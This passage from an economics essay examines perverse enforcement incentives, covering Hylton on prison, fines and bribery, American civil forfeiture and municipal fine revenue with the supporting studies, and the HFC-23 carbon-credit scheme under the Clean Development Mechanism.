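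However, prison has an advantage over fines because it physically prevents people from committing crimes outside. A burglar who has paid a fine can burgle another house the same night. Hylton cites an average cost of $31,286 per American prisoner in 2010. Suppose a year inside also costs the prisoner $10,000. Keeping him there would still be worthwhile if it prevented five burglaries with a net harm of $10,000 each, even if it deterred nobody.

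Incapacitation therefore weakens the case for fines. Hylton would imprison violent offenders who cannot be deterred, but not people who pose little danger to others, unless prison deters them much better than cheaper penalties do. An executive who fixed prices to make money, for example, could forfeit the money instead. The result resembles Dittmann's, with prison for serious crimes and fines for many lesser ones, but Hylton's reason is different and applies even if enforcers can be trusted completely.

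Critics also object that execution costs more than imprisonment in the United States. Friedman has conceded this, so the American death penalty is no longer a good example of a cheap punishment. But his worry in *A Different Argument Against the Death Penalty* about decisions whose burden falls on somebody else still applies. Under American procedure, the state bears some of the burden of an execution, but the person executed still bears the largest part.

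### Who profits from prison

Friedman expects the expense of prison to restrain a government. But much of what taxpayers spend on prisons is income for others, including guards and private prison companies. According to Hylton, both groups lobby for longer sentences and wider use of prison, and they support politicians who promise these policies. Taxpayers lose more in total than these groups gain, but each taxpayer loses too little to follow the issue closely, and prisoners have little political influence.

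Hylton's best evidence is the increase in the number of women in American prisons and jails, from 26,378 in 1980 to 215,332 in 2014. He argues that women did not become much more criminal over this period and that most of the increase came from drug laws. More than 60% of the women were locked up for nonviolent crimes. In his view, imprisoning them did little to deter crime, so deterrence can't explain the increase.

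The figures show that the use of an expensive punishment can grow enormously, but not that guards or prison companies caused the growth. Legislators might have passed the same drug laws because voters were afraid of drugs. Comparing states with strong and weak guards' unions would provide better evidence. Hylton describes his own look at the data as preliminary.

Police can also profit from the threat of prison by taking bribes. Hylton cites *The Economist*'s figures from Bangladesh, where police made more than 10,000 arrests in 2016 after the prime minister ordered them to pursue suspected terrorist sympathisers. The average bribe for release was between $102 and $255. For a member of the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami it could reach $1,250, five months' pay for an average officer. People paid to avoid detention rather than a fine, so the police made money even though the punishment was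 inefficient.

Bribery is therefore a serious problem for Friedman's argument, because a threat of prison can be worth as much to a corrupt officer as a fine. Hylton adds that harsher penalties and wider discretion both make larger bribes possible. This is also a reason to doubt the efficient policy in Landes and Posner's model, which combines a very high fine with few convictions. An officer who can threaten a ruinous fine has a lot of power, and bribes are easier to hide when there are fewer officers.

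Friedman's point about the expense of prison still partly holds, because taxpayers can refuse to pay for more imprisonment. Whether they refuse often enough depends on politics, and we can't infer it from the ratio of costs.

### Keeping the fine and removing the gain

If the problem comes from what enforcers receive, a government could keep using fines but send the money to someone other than the enforcers. This would preserve most of the savings Becker wanted. It would also make prison unnecessary as a restraint on enforcers, although some offenders might still need to be locked up for other reasons.

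Hylton would allow fines to fund criminal justice only where enforcement prevents substantial harm, as with robbery, and not for offences such as marijuana possession. He starts from Becker's principle that offenders should bear the full cost of their offences, including the cost of catching them, so a robber should help to pay for the police. But the principle assumes that enforcement follows automatically from a crime. If officers can choose which laws to enforce, paying them from fines may subsidise enforcement that is not worth its cost.

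Hylton would also keep the money away from anyone who can influence the number of fines. That includes judges, who might believe a police officer over a defendant if fines paid for their courts. Spending the revenue on something the police would otherwise have had to buy, such as new cars, would still benefit them, because they could use the savings for something else. He suggests spending it on education and job training for prisoners, or on defence lawyers for people accused of crimes, in which case fines would help defendants challenge the police in court.

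Even this can create bad incentives. If courts fined defendants for arriving late and gave the money to the public defender's office, its lawyers would gain when their clients were late. Hylton proposes withholding money that results from the office's own failings, or giving defendants vouchers for private lawyers.

Removing the enforcer's gain creates a different opportunity for corruption, as Landes and Posner noticed when they considered taxing private enforcers. Suppose an offender owes $2,000 and the enforcer may keep only $500 of it. Any bribe between $500 and $2,000 leaves both of them better off than the official fine. If the enforcer may keep nothing, any bribe under $2,000 does. Landes and Posner do not regard this objection as decisive, because governments can punish bribery. They point out that an employee could also bribe his employer not to deduct income tax, and nobody thinks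 this is a good reason to abolish the tax.

A government that follows Hylton's advice may therefore get fewer unjustified fines but more bribes. Which effect is larger presumably depends on officers' pay, their chance of being reported and the size of the fines. Where officers rarely take bribes, sending the fine revenue elsewhere looks clearly better than letting the police keep it, but smaller fines might help more where bribery is common.

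The economist Robin Hanson recommends nearly the opposite in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, where he proposes paying large bounties to many competing private enforcers. He argues that police get away with misconduct because government employees protect one another, and that competing enforcers would have less reason to stay silent about each other's crimes. In Landes and Posner's model, competition makes overenforcement worse, but the model leaves out the collusion among officers that Hanson wants to prevent. His plan might reduce corruption and still lead to too many prosecutions.

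Hylton's remedy is easier to try because it only changes who receives the money. It fails if enforcers can recover the money indirectly, for example through a larger budget when they impose more fines. American police agencies have found ways around bans on keeping the property they seize.

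## Police forfeiture and fine revenue in the United States

Friedman's modern example is civil forfeiture, which lets police departments in most American states keep the proceeds from property they seize even if no one is convicted. This makes it the main test of his prediction that enforcers who profit from punishment will punish too much. Fines are a weaker test because most of the money goes to the city rather than the police.

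### How civil forfeiture works

Police can seize property without arresting anyone if they have probable cause to believe that someone used it in a crime or obtained it through one. In January 2019, Detroit police stopped Stephanie Wilson, a nursing student who was giving her former boyfriend a lift. According to the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against forfeiture, the officers found no drugs and arrested neither of them, but they took her car.

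The government then brings a case against the property instead of its owner. Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok (2019), in *To Serve and Collect*, give the example of *U.S. v. One 2003 Mercedes Benz CL500*. Since no person is on trial, the owner has no right to a lawyer at public expense. She must also challenge the seizure by a deadline. Wilson had 20 days, missed it and lost the car for good.

If an owner challenges the seizure, the government usually has to show only that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An owner who says that somebody else used her property in a crime without her knowledge must often prove it. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that owners of seized cars are entitled to a timely forfeiture hearing, but not to a separate, earlier hearing on whether the police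 may keep the car in the meantime.

Most seizures are too small to be worth a lawsuit. Across 21 states with data, the median cash forfeiture averaged $1,276, enough to pay for just over four hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. When nobody files a claim, the government wins by default, in effect on the officer's original suspicion alone.

For most of American history, the government used civil forfeiture mainly against ships and cargoes whose owners were out of reach or had not paid customs duties. Congress extended it to the drug trade in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1984 law let federal law enforcement agencies keep the proceeds. Many states followed, and by 2021, 44 states gave law enforcement some of the proceeds or, in many cases, all of them. Michigan's agencies keep all the proceeds from drug-related forfeitures and 75% of those from other forfeitures. Maine, Nebraska and New Mexico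 have abolished civil forfeiture, and Arizona has required a conviction in most cases since 2021.

State and federal governments took in about $3 billion through forfeiture in 2018. That total includes criminal forfeiture, which requires a conviction. Civil cases are far more common in places that count the two separately. In Arizona, 93% of forfeitures in 2018 and 2019 were civil and 3% were criminal.

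Seizing cash resembles a fine, because the police gain roughly what the owner loses. Seizing a car is less efficient, because an owner who needs it to get to work may lose far more than its sale brings in. In 2017, nearly all the vehicles taken by the programme that later seized Wilson's car were worth less than $1,000. Police seized a second car from Wilson in June 2019, again without arresting her. She could get it back for $1,800 plus towing and storage, almost double what she had paid for it.

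### The case for letting police keep the money

Police and prosecutors argue that forfeiture takes away the cash and vehicles that criminals would use for further crimes, and makes crime less profitable. They say the proceeds can then pay for more police work or drug education, and they regard innocent people's losses as regrettable exceptions.

They also argue that Congress intended the financial incentive to make agencies pursue drug crime more vigorously. In 2019, a prosecutor's office in Hawaii opposed a bill that would have removed the incentive, warning that agencies would probably give forfeiture cases lower priority. In doing so, the office conceded the first half of Friedman's prediction, that agencies enforce more when they keep the money. The remaining disagreement is about whether the additional enforcement is worth having.

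Much of the research comes from critics of forfeiture. The Institute for Justice, which represents property owners in court, published three of the analyses below: a study of five states, a national study of federal payments and an analysis of New Mexico's reform. This is a reason to check the methods closely and give more weight to results that other researchers have also found. Forfeiture's defenders have published little statistical evidence.

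### Whether police respond to revenue

If police use forfeiture to raise money, they should use it more when money is short. Brian Kelly, an economist at Seattle University, tested this in *Does Forfeiture Work?* (2021), a study for the Institute for Justice. He followed several hundred police agencies in Arizona, Hawaii, Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota from 2005 to 2013, a period that included a severe recession. Because he followed the same agencies throughout, lasting differences between them, such as being near a busy drug route, could not explain any link between tight budgets and forfeiture.

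When local unemployment rose by one percentage point, forfeiture proceeds rose by about 12%. This evidence is only suggestive, because if unemployment had no effect, chance would still produce a result at least this large up to one time in ten. Kelly also expected forfeiture to fall as personal incomes rose, but it did not.

Unemployment might also increase drug dealing, which would lead to more seizures even if police never considered their budgets. Kelly controlled for reported crime, but his crime figures leave out drug offences, which lead to most forfeitures. He also lacked budget data for most police agencies, so he used unemployment as a proxy for a shortage of money.

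In an earlier national study, *Fighting Crime or Raising Revenue?* (2019), Kelly found a similar pattern in a federal programme that shares forfeiture proceeds with local police. A one-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with 9% more seizures. This makes it less likely that the five-state result was due to chance, but unemployment could still have led to more seizures by increasing drug crime.

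To better separate the two explanations, Makowsky and colleagues compared how local budget deficits affected arrests in states where police could keep at least half of the proceeds and in states where they could not. If deficits simply come with more crime, arrests should respond similarly in both groups, but if police are looking for money, the response should be stronger where they can keep it. The data covered 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments in 36 states between 2002 and 2012.

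Drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people rose with deficits in the states where police kept the proceeds, relative to the other states. Drug arrests of white people did not, nor did total drug arrests, although the estimate for the total is very imprecise. Drunk-driving arrests followed the same racial pattern. Prostitution arrests showed the relative increase among white people too. Arrests for violent crime, which seldom bring in money, showed no clear effect for Black or white people and a weak one for Hispanic people.

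These estimates suggest that the prospect of revenue prevented a decline in arrests that budget cuts would otherwise have caused, although Makowsky and colleagues describe the results as increases in arrests. A deficit larger by 10% of local spending was associated with about 12% fewer drug arrests of Black people where police could not keep the proceeds, and with almost no change where they could. This still supports Friedman's argument, because police continued to make the arrests that brought in revenue.

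The racial difference may come from officers' prejudice, but it could also arise without it. Makowsky and colleagues point out that police can observe street dealing more easily than dealing in private homes, and that poorer people are less able to hire a lawyer or complain effectively. A department seeking easy revenue would therefore focus on poorer neighbourhoods where drugs are sold on the street, even if its officers had no racial preference.

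The study's main weakness is its small comparison group. Only five of the 36 states prevented police from keeping the proceeds, and they accounted for 11% of the observations. If those five states differed in some other way that affected how their police responded to deficits, the comparison would be misleading.

A rule that lets police keep the proceeds may also be worth less to them than it seems. If a department seizes $100,000 and the county responds by cutting its police budget by $60,000, the department gains only $40,000. Baicker and Jacobson's *Finders Keepers* (2007) combined data on drug seizures with county budgets and found that counties did take back part of the money. Police made more drug arrests when they could keep more after these cuts. Counties choose their police budgets, so something else, such as a change in local drug crime, could have affected both the budgets and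 the arrests. But the result suggests that reformers should consider who ends up with the money as well as who receives it first.

Fines give police a less direct incentive than forfeiture does. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2020) notes that fine revenue generally goes into the city's general fund. But the mayor or council usually appoints the police chief and influences the police budget, so a city that wants revenue can pressure its police. In 2015, the US Department of Justice found such pressure in Ferguson, Missouri. City officials routinely urged the police chief to raise more money through enforcement, and officers of all ranks said the department stressed revenue heavily. From 2011 to 2013, 95% of the people charged with "Manner of Walking in Roadway" were African American.

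Ferguson was an extreme case, but other towns also depend on this money. According to Arnold Ventures' *When Police Become Tax Collectors*, researchers in 2019 counted more than 580 municipalities that received at least 10% of their budget from fines, fees and other court revenue. In 80 of them, this revenue made up more than half of the budget. Many of the offences are minor, and fines were the best punishment for minor offences in Dittmann's model.

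Legislators also act as if police budgets depend on forfeiture. Reason's *Civil Forfeiture Does Not Seem To Reduce Drug Use* describes an Arizona bill that would have required a conviction before property could be forfeited. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously but failed in the House a year before the state's reform, partly because members worried about the effect on law enforcement budgets.

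None of these studies is conclusive, but they use different data and have different weaknesses, and prosecutors expect police to respond to the incentive. Police very likely do respond, though the size of the response is uncertain.

### Whether the outcome is worse

Drug arrests that police make to raise money could still leave a town better off if they reduce crime. Kelly therefore also asked whether forfeiture revenue helped police in his five states solve crimes. An additional $1,000 per officer had no clear effect on the share of all reported crimes that police solved the following year. Police solved 7 fewer of every 1,000 violent crimes and 2 more of every 1,000 property crimes, though the evidence for the property crime increase was weaker.

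The fall in solved violent crimes might mean that officers moved to drug cases, as Kelly suggests. But he ran eight tests on solved crimes, some on overlapping data, and that many tests can produce a few odd results by chance. His safer conclusion is that the money produced no visible improvement. He also found no link between forfeiture revenue and drug use on any of four measures, including cocaine and marijuana use. This is a problem for defenders of forfeiture, since reducing drug use was its main purpose.

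Goldstein and colleagues used data on 5,935 municipalities for 2007 and 2012 and found that cities that got a larger share of their own revenue from fines, fees and forfeitures solved fewer violent and property crimes. The result for violent crime came entirely from cities with fewer than 28,010 people. This fits the idea that raising revenue takes police time away from investigations, because officers in small departments do many kinds of work, while big-city detectives don't usually write traffic tickets.

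A city might also rely on fines because it is badly run or in decline, and solve few crimes for the same reason. Goldstein and colleagues addressed this problem by using commuting times. Longer commutes give police more opportunities to write tickets but should not otherwise affect whether detectives solve crimes. With this method, a 1% increase in the revenue share was associated with a fall of 6.1 percentage points in the share of violent crimes solved and 8.3 points in the share of property crimes solved.

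These estimates are too large to take literally. The average city got 2% of its revenue from fines and similar sources. At the estimated rate, a city that got 10% would solve about 66 fewer of every 100 property crimes than the average city, but police in Kelly's five states solved only about 27% of all reported crimes. Commuting may well affect investigations in other ways, since a burglary will have fewer witnesses in a town where most residents are away all day. The finding that heavy reliance on fines goes with fewer solved crimes is more credible than the estimated size of the effect.

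The best evidence for the other side comes from *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2021), which studies the 1984 federal law that let local police keep up to 80% of forfeiture proceeds when they worked with federal agencies. The law mattered most in states that had previously let police keep less, so the paper compares those states with the others before and after 1984. Where police could now keep more, crime fell by about 17%. Drug arrests rose by about 37%, so the police responded to the money. Traffic deaths also increased, apparently because officers spent less time on traffic enforcement.

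A fall in crime of that size would probably outweigh many wrongful seizures in an economist's calculation. However, states did not choose their forfeiture laws at random, and crack cocaine spread through American cities at different times after 1984. If it spread later or less widely in the states where police gained most from the law, crime there would have fallen relative to other states even if forfeiture had no effect.

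Kelly's results contradict this study less directly than it may seem, because he measured the share of crimes that police solved and how many people used drugs, not the number of crimes committed. A policy could prevent burglaries without changing either figure. He also studied a period more than 20 years later, when police had been keeping forfeiture money for a generation. The first agencies to profit in the 1980s may have pursued major dealers, while later agencies seized smaller sums, such as $1,276 from one driver.

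Ticketing drivers for revenue can also have benefits. In *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (2011), Makowsky and Stratmann found that towns short of money wrote more traffic tickets and that the additional tickets reduced accidents. A driver ticketed because the town needs money was often speeding anyway, and may slow down afterwards.

The incentive may have reduced crime compared with the rules before 1984, under which many police departments kept little or nothing from forfeitures. But to show that civil forfeiture is worse than having none, critics need evidence from a place that abolished it.

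New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture in 2015 and also stopped police from profiting from criminal forfeiture. The Institute for Justice compared the state with neighbouring Colorado and Texas and found no meaningful increase in crime or decline in arrest rates after the reform. If this is right, New Mexico stopped taking property from unconvicted people without visibly harming public safety, and civil forfeiture was worse than the alternative.

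But this is a single state compared with two neighbours, and crime rates change for many reasons, so a small increase could easily go unnoticed. The reform was also incomplete at first, because Albuquerque, the state's largest city, kept seizing cars under its own ordinance until 2018. Still, the result makes it unlikely that abolition causes the large rise in crime that simply reversing the 17% fall found by Kantor and colleagues would predict.

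Friedman worried most about innocent people, but none of these studies counts how many owners had done nothing wrong. That would be hard to count because most owners never challenge the seizure, so no court examines the facts. Stories like Wilson's show that the law allows innocent people to lose property, but not how often this happens. The research therefore supports Friedman's claim about incentives much better than his claim that the result is too much punishment. The evidence on crime is mixed. Civil forfeiture looks worse than abolition mainly if one gives substantial weight to people who lose property without a conviction, as many Americans of both parties do.

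### How agencies got around state bans

Several states have kept forfeiture proceeds away from the police, as Hylton recommends for fines. Maine paid them into its general fund even before it abolished civil forfeiture. But local police can still receive up to 80% of the proceeds through the federal equitable sharing programme when property is forfeited under federal law.

Local police can take part in two ways. In a joint operation, local and federal officers investigate together and share what they seize. In an adoption, local police seize the property alone, then ask a federal agency to take over the case. Suppose officers find $10,000 in a car. In a state that lets police keep nothing, their department can get up to $8,000 if a federal agency adopts the case. In a state that lets police keep everything, adoption would cost the department at least $2,000, so it would have little reason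 to ask.

If police think this way, we would expect them to use the federal programme most where state law is least generous. Makowsky and colleagues cite earlier research showing that federal sharing increases as state forfeiture laws become stricter. The Institute for Justice reports a 2018 comparison in which agencies in states with the lowest incentives and strongest protections for owners received more than twice as much federal money each as agencies in states with the highest incentives and weakest protections.

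States with strict laws may differ from others in other ways, such as how often federal agents work there, so the comparison doesn't prove that police were avoiding state law. But it is hard to see why else stronger protection for owners would go with more federal money. The police chief of Columbia, Missouri, described forfeiture money as "kind of like pennies from heaven", although Makowsky and colleagues classify Missouri as a state where police can't keep most of the proceeds. His department must have received the money through the federal programme, or because nobody enforced the state law on where it should go.

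In January 2015, Attorney General Eric Holder announced an end to almost all adoptions. Kelly's figures for payments from the Justice Department's forfeiture fund show what happened next:

| Year | Adoption payments | Amount | Joint operation payments | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5,111 | $59.8 million | 46,415 | $413.2 million |
| 2015 | 3,964 | $43.6 million | 49,871 | $451.3 million |
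| 2016 | 1,034 | $12.3 million | 44,158 | $369.9 million |

The amount paid for adoptions fell by about 80% in two years. Payments for joint operations rose in 2015 but then dropped below their 2014 level, so there is no clear sign that agencies made up the loss by involving federal officers from the start. Payments can arrive long after a seizure, so two years of data are not enough to be certain.

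The policy nevertheless left most of the incentive in place, because adoptions accounted for only about 14% of the money that the Justice Department shared with state and local police between 2000 and 2016. Joint operations accounted for the rest. In 2017, the department under Attorney General Jeff Sessions allowed adoptions again, with added safeguards that critics consider too weak.

A state can close this route by forbidding its police to transfer seized property to federal agencies. New Mexico's 2015 law allows such transfers only if the property is worth more than $50,000, which excludes the typical small seizure. Congress could go further by passing the FAIR Act, which would end equitable sharing and send federal forfeiture proceeds to the Treasury's general fund, so that neither local nor federal officers would profit. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in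 2023, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it.

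## Carbon credits for destroying the gas HFC-23

Police who keep what they seize have a reason to seize more. In the 2000s, some chemical factories had a similar reason to make more of the greenhouse gas HFC-23, because buyers in richer countries paid them to destroy it. The buyers paid through carbon trading, which many economists favour because it cuts emissions wherever that is cheapest.

### Why carbon trading counts as efficient

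A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. Suppose a German power station would have to spend €40 to avoid emitting one tonne, while a Chinese factory could avoid one for €5. If the power station pays the factory €10 to make the cut instead, the power station saves €30 and the factory gains €5. The €10 just moves from one to the other, so the total cost of the reduction falls from €40 to €5.

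The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, applied this idea worldwide. It limited the emissions of developed countries from 2008 to 2012. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), projects in developing countries, which had no limits, could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they prevented from being emitted, or the equivalent amount of another gas. Developed countries and their companies could buy these credits and count them towards their own limits. A related scheme, Joint Implementation, covered projects in countries that had limits, such as Russia. According to *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara, 2008), the CDM was based on the idea that building a clean power station in a growing economy costs far less than replacing a working one in a rich country.

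Each credit allows its buyer to emit one more tonne, so even a perfect credit leaves total emissions unchanged and only makes the limit cheaper to meet. A credit for a reduction that never happened, or that would have happened anyway, raises total emissions. The CDM's Executive Board therefore had to estimate each project's baseline, which is the amount the project would have emitted without the credits.

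### What a tonne of waste gas earned

HFC-23 is a waste gas that forms when factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for Teflon. Making 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 produces between 1.5 and 4 tonnes of HFC-23. Most producers in developed countries had begun to destroy it voluntarily, but those in developing countries released all of it before the CDM. Under the treaty, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

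Wara's figures from the mid-2000s show what this meant for a factory whose waste was 3% of its output:

| For each tonne of HFC-23 | |
|---|---|
| Credits earned | 11,700 |
| Revenue at €10 a credit | €117,000 |
| Cost of destroying the gas | €2,950 |
| Profit from the credits | €114,050 |
| Sales of the 33.3 tonnes of HCFC-22 made with it | €53,300 |

The profit from the waste was more than twice the sales revenue from the product. On these figures, the waste is worth more than the product if a credit sells for more than about €4.80. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that the price peaked above €24 in 2008 and that destruction costs less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Even at €1 per tonne, the factory would spend €11,700 and keep €105,300.

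A payment that only covers the cost of destroying HFC-23 gives a factory no reason to make more of the waste gas. A slightly higher payment may not either, because the factory would have to produce more HCFC-22 or let a larger share of its raw materials turn into HFC-23, and both cost money. But after the cost of destruction, the credits brought in €3.42 for each kilogram of HCFC-22, while the HCFC-22 itself sold for €1.60 a kilogram. A factory could have given its HCFC-22 away and still made money, provided it cost less than €3.42 a kilogram to make.

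### The first limits on credits

In 2004, the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, warned the Board that credits would greatly affect the cost of producing HCFC-22, which also damages the ozone layer (Öko-Institut 2004). The Board ordered a review that September, according to the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC 2005).

According to the CDM Methodologies Panel, the Board's technical advisers, the revised 2005 rules capped credits in two ways. A factory could earn credits on no more HCFC-22 per year than it had made in its best year between 2000 and 2004. It also earned nothing for HFC-23 waste above a fixed share of that output. The share was the factory's lowest past ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 or 3%, whichever was lower. Factories that had operated for fewer than three years between 2000 and 2004 could earn no credits.

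The American company DuPont had argued for a much lower ratio, because its own plant produced only 1.3% waste. Project developers replied that their factories could not match this. DuPont had a commercial interest in strict rules, since it made HCFC-22 but could not earn the credits. The Board settled on 3%, although it had data from only two factories.

### Evidence that factories made more waste

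Michael Wara, a Stanford law professor, first criticised the credits in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (*Nature*, 2007). His main objection then was to the price. In an interview for Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), he said that rich countries were pouring their money into a single industry, which was probably not the best way to spend it.

In his 2008 article, he examined how much factories produced in the years that would set their caps. From 2002 to 2004, HCFC-22 output at participating factories grew by 50%, while market analysts had predicted 33% growth for developing countries. The average waste ratio of all 19 projects was 2.99%, almost exactly the maximum that could earn credits.

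Wara calls this evidence circumstantial, since growing demand for refrigerant could also explain the additional output. The waste ratios are even weaker evidence. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) report that the 12 projects they studied, 11 of them in China, had an average ratio of 3.2% in 2002, before the owners knew about the credits. A ratio near 3% therefore isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation. By 2012 the average had fallen to 2.83%, still about twice DuPont's ratio.

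*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) had a better test because it compared periods when factories could earn credits with periods when they could not. For example, a factory that reached its annual cap in October earned nothing for the waste it destroyed in November. The factories made significantly less HFC-23 in the periods without credits, and the scheme's rules appeared to determine how much HCFC-22 they made. According to the campaign group EIA, two factories lowered their waste ratios while they could not earn credits and raised them afterwards. Another stopped making HCFC-22 until it became eligible again.

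This is much stronger evidence than Wara's, because demand for refrigerant is unlikely to stop and start on the dates set by a crediting scheme. But not every factory was so blatant. Only two of the 12 that Munnings and colleagues studied cut monthly output below a quarter of its average after reaching the cap.

The clearest case comes from Russia. In a 2015 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied Joint Implementation projects there that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another potent greenhouse gas. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* identifies one of the sites as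 the KCKK Polymer plant in the Kirov region. According to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), output of the main product did not rise to match. Growing demand is therefore a poor explanation for the extra waste gas, because it would have raised output of the main product too.

Kollmuss told reporters that researchers could not prove fraud, only that production rose as soon as it could earn credits. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* also reports that Michael Yulkin, of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre, rejected the claims. The factories may not have needed to commit fraud, because once the safeguards were gone, making more waste could have been profitable and within the rules.

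### How the regulators responded

In 2010 the campaign group CDM Watch asked the Board to rewrite the CDM rules. The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended them in a question-and-answer page. EIA (2010) attacked that page as evasive. In a note on the request, the CDM Methodologies Panel pointed out that waste ratios vary with a plant's workload and the type and age of its catalyst, and that the average was falling. It added that factories have a reason to keep waste low, because HFC-23 uses up fluorine that could go into the product.

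Factories had a reason to limit waste, but it was tiny compared with the credits. For each kilogram of HFC-23 waste, a factory lost roughly a kilogram of HCFC-22, worth €1.60, but below the cap it earned €117 in credits. EIA reports that the Panel investigated and confirmed the specific concerns in the request.

CDM Watch's *Perverse incentives of HFC-23 projects* (2010) proposed cutting the credits by more than 90%. The following year, CDM Watch (2011) argued that factories should earn credits only for waste equal to 0.2% of their output. The table below shows the effect at €10 a credit for a factory whose actual waste is 3%:

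| Waste that earns credits, as a share of output | Credits per tonne of HFC-23 destroyed | Profit per tonne destroyed | Profit per kilogram of HCFC-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11,700 | €114,050 | €3.42 |
| 1% | 3,900 | €36,050 | €1.08 |
| 0.2% | 780 | €4,850 | €0.15 |

Destroying the gas is profitable in every row, but at a ratio of 0.2% the credits add too little to make unwanted refrigerant worth producing. The Panel considered ratios of 1% and 1.2% in *Approaches for AM0001*. EIA's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011) reports that the Board cut the credits by two-thirds in November 2011. CDM Watch had already objected that even at 1% the credits could be worth more than the cost of making HCFC-22. Projects also kept their old rules until their current crediting period ended, in most cases in 2013 or later.

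Calel (2011) argues in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, that better baselines cannot solve the problem. Suppose a factory would emit the equivalent of 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide without an incinerator and 1,000 tonnes with one, and that it would not operate at all without credits. The Board would prefer it not to operate. But once the factory is running, it will emit 100,000 tonnes if the Board refuses credits and 1,000 if the Board grants them, so the Board grants them. The factory's owners expect this and start production.

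Calel's model leaves out the buyers of the credits, who may emit another 99,000 tonnes. If the Board counts those emissions, the total is 100,000 tonnes whether it grants the credits or not, and it has no reason to give in. The actual Board did refuse credits to new factories, even though they then released their waste. Calel's argument fits better if the Board cares mainly about emissions from the factory seeking credits, or fears blame for them.

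The Chinese government might have ended the problem by ordering factories to destroy the gas, but then the reductions would no longer have been additional and the credits would have stopped. Instead it taxed the credit revenue at 65%, which raised more than $2 billion by 2008. The tax made overproduction less attractive. Wara estimates that, with the tax, credits had to sell for about €15 each before it was profitable to make HCFC-22 for the credits alone. But the tax also gave the government a stake in keeping the scheme.

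### The European ban and emissions afterwards

The European Union barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and New Zealand imposed a similar ban in December 2012. According to the trade publication Cooling Post, the EU acted to stop producers from making unwanted HFC-23 for the credits. China responded by threatening to release huge amounts of the gas. The threat was credible because the factories had no other financial reason to run their incinerators. Munnings and colleagues estimated that the emissions could equal about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

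From 2015, China and India introduced their own programmes to reduce HFC-23 emissions. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. They then estimated actual emissions from the amount of the gas in the atmosphere, and found that emissions had risen to a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018.

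Emissions have since declined, but not nearly as far as governments report. In *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, Adam, Western and colleagues estimate that emissions peaked at 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and had fallen to 14,000 tonnes by 2023. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment has required its members to destroy HFC-23 as far as possible. According to IGSD (2024), an environmental policy institute, China requires factories to pause production when they can neither destroy nor store the gas. Yet Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports that air samples from a South Korean island suggest China kept emitting large volumes after it ratified the amendment in 2021.

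Measured HFC-23 emissions in 2023 exceeded reported emissions by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes, according to EFCTC's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), an industry body's summary. Scientists can't yet say who is responsible for all of the excess. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat (2025) notes that regional measurements account for only about 43% of global emissions, and that the unexplained emissions could come from factories that destroy less than they report or from an unknown source.

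These measurements show that a government can announce the destruction of a gas without achieving it. They leave open whether the credits had caused extra production, since many factories never took part in the credit program.

### Compared with no scheme and with paying the cost

Factories in the CDM destroyed HFC-23 that they would otherwise have released, but they also made extra gas because of the scheme and sold credits for destroying it. Munnings and colleagues estimate, in their central case, that the 12 projects received credits for about 5,900 tonnes of reductions that were not real. The projects also destroyed about the same amount without receiving credits, because the caps stayed fixed while production would have grown anyway. The two amounts almost cancel, so total emissions were about the same as they would have been without the scheme.

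This estimate depends heavily on guesses about what the factories would have done without credits. Excluding an idealised case in which nobody exploits the rules, the results range from an increase in emissions equivalent to 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to a decrease of 503 million. The largest increases assume that factories would soon have installed incinerators without being paid. That seems unlikely, because Munnings and colleagues know of no factory in a developing country that did so outside the CDM.

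The estimate omits two things that have opposite effects. First, the Scientific Assessment Panel (2025), which advises the parties to the ozone treaty, now rates a tonne of HFC-23 as equal to 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The 11,700 credits for each tonne therefore permitted less warming than the destroyed gas would have caused. Over the roughly 41,500 tonnes in the central estimate, the difference is about 125 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Second, HCFC-22 is also a greenhouse gas, about 1,810 times as potent as carbon dioxide, and 69,000 additional tonnes of it leaking would cancel that gain. Developing countries made about 237,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2005 alone. Nobody knows how much of the HCFC-22 made for credits replaced output from other factories or ended up in plastics, from which it does not escape.

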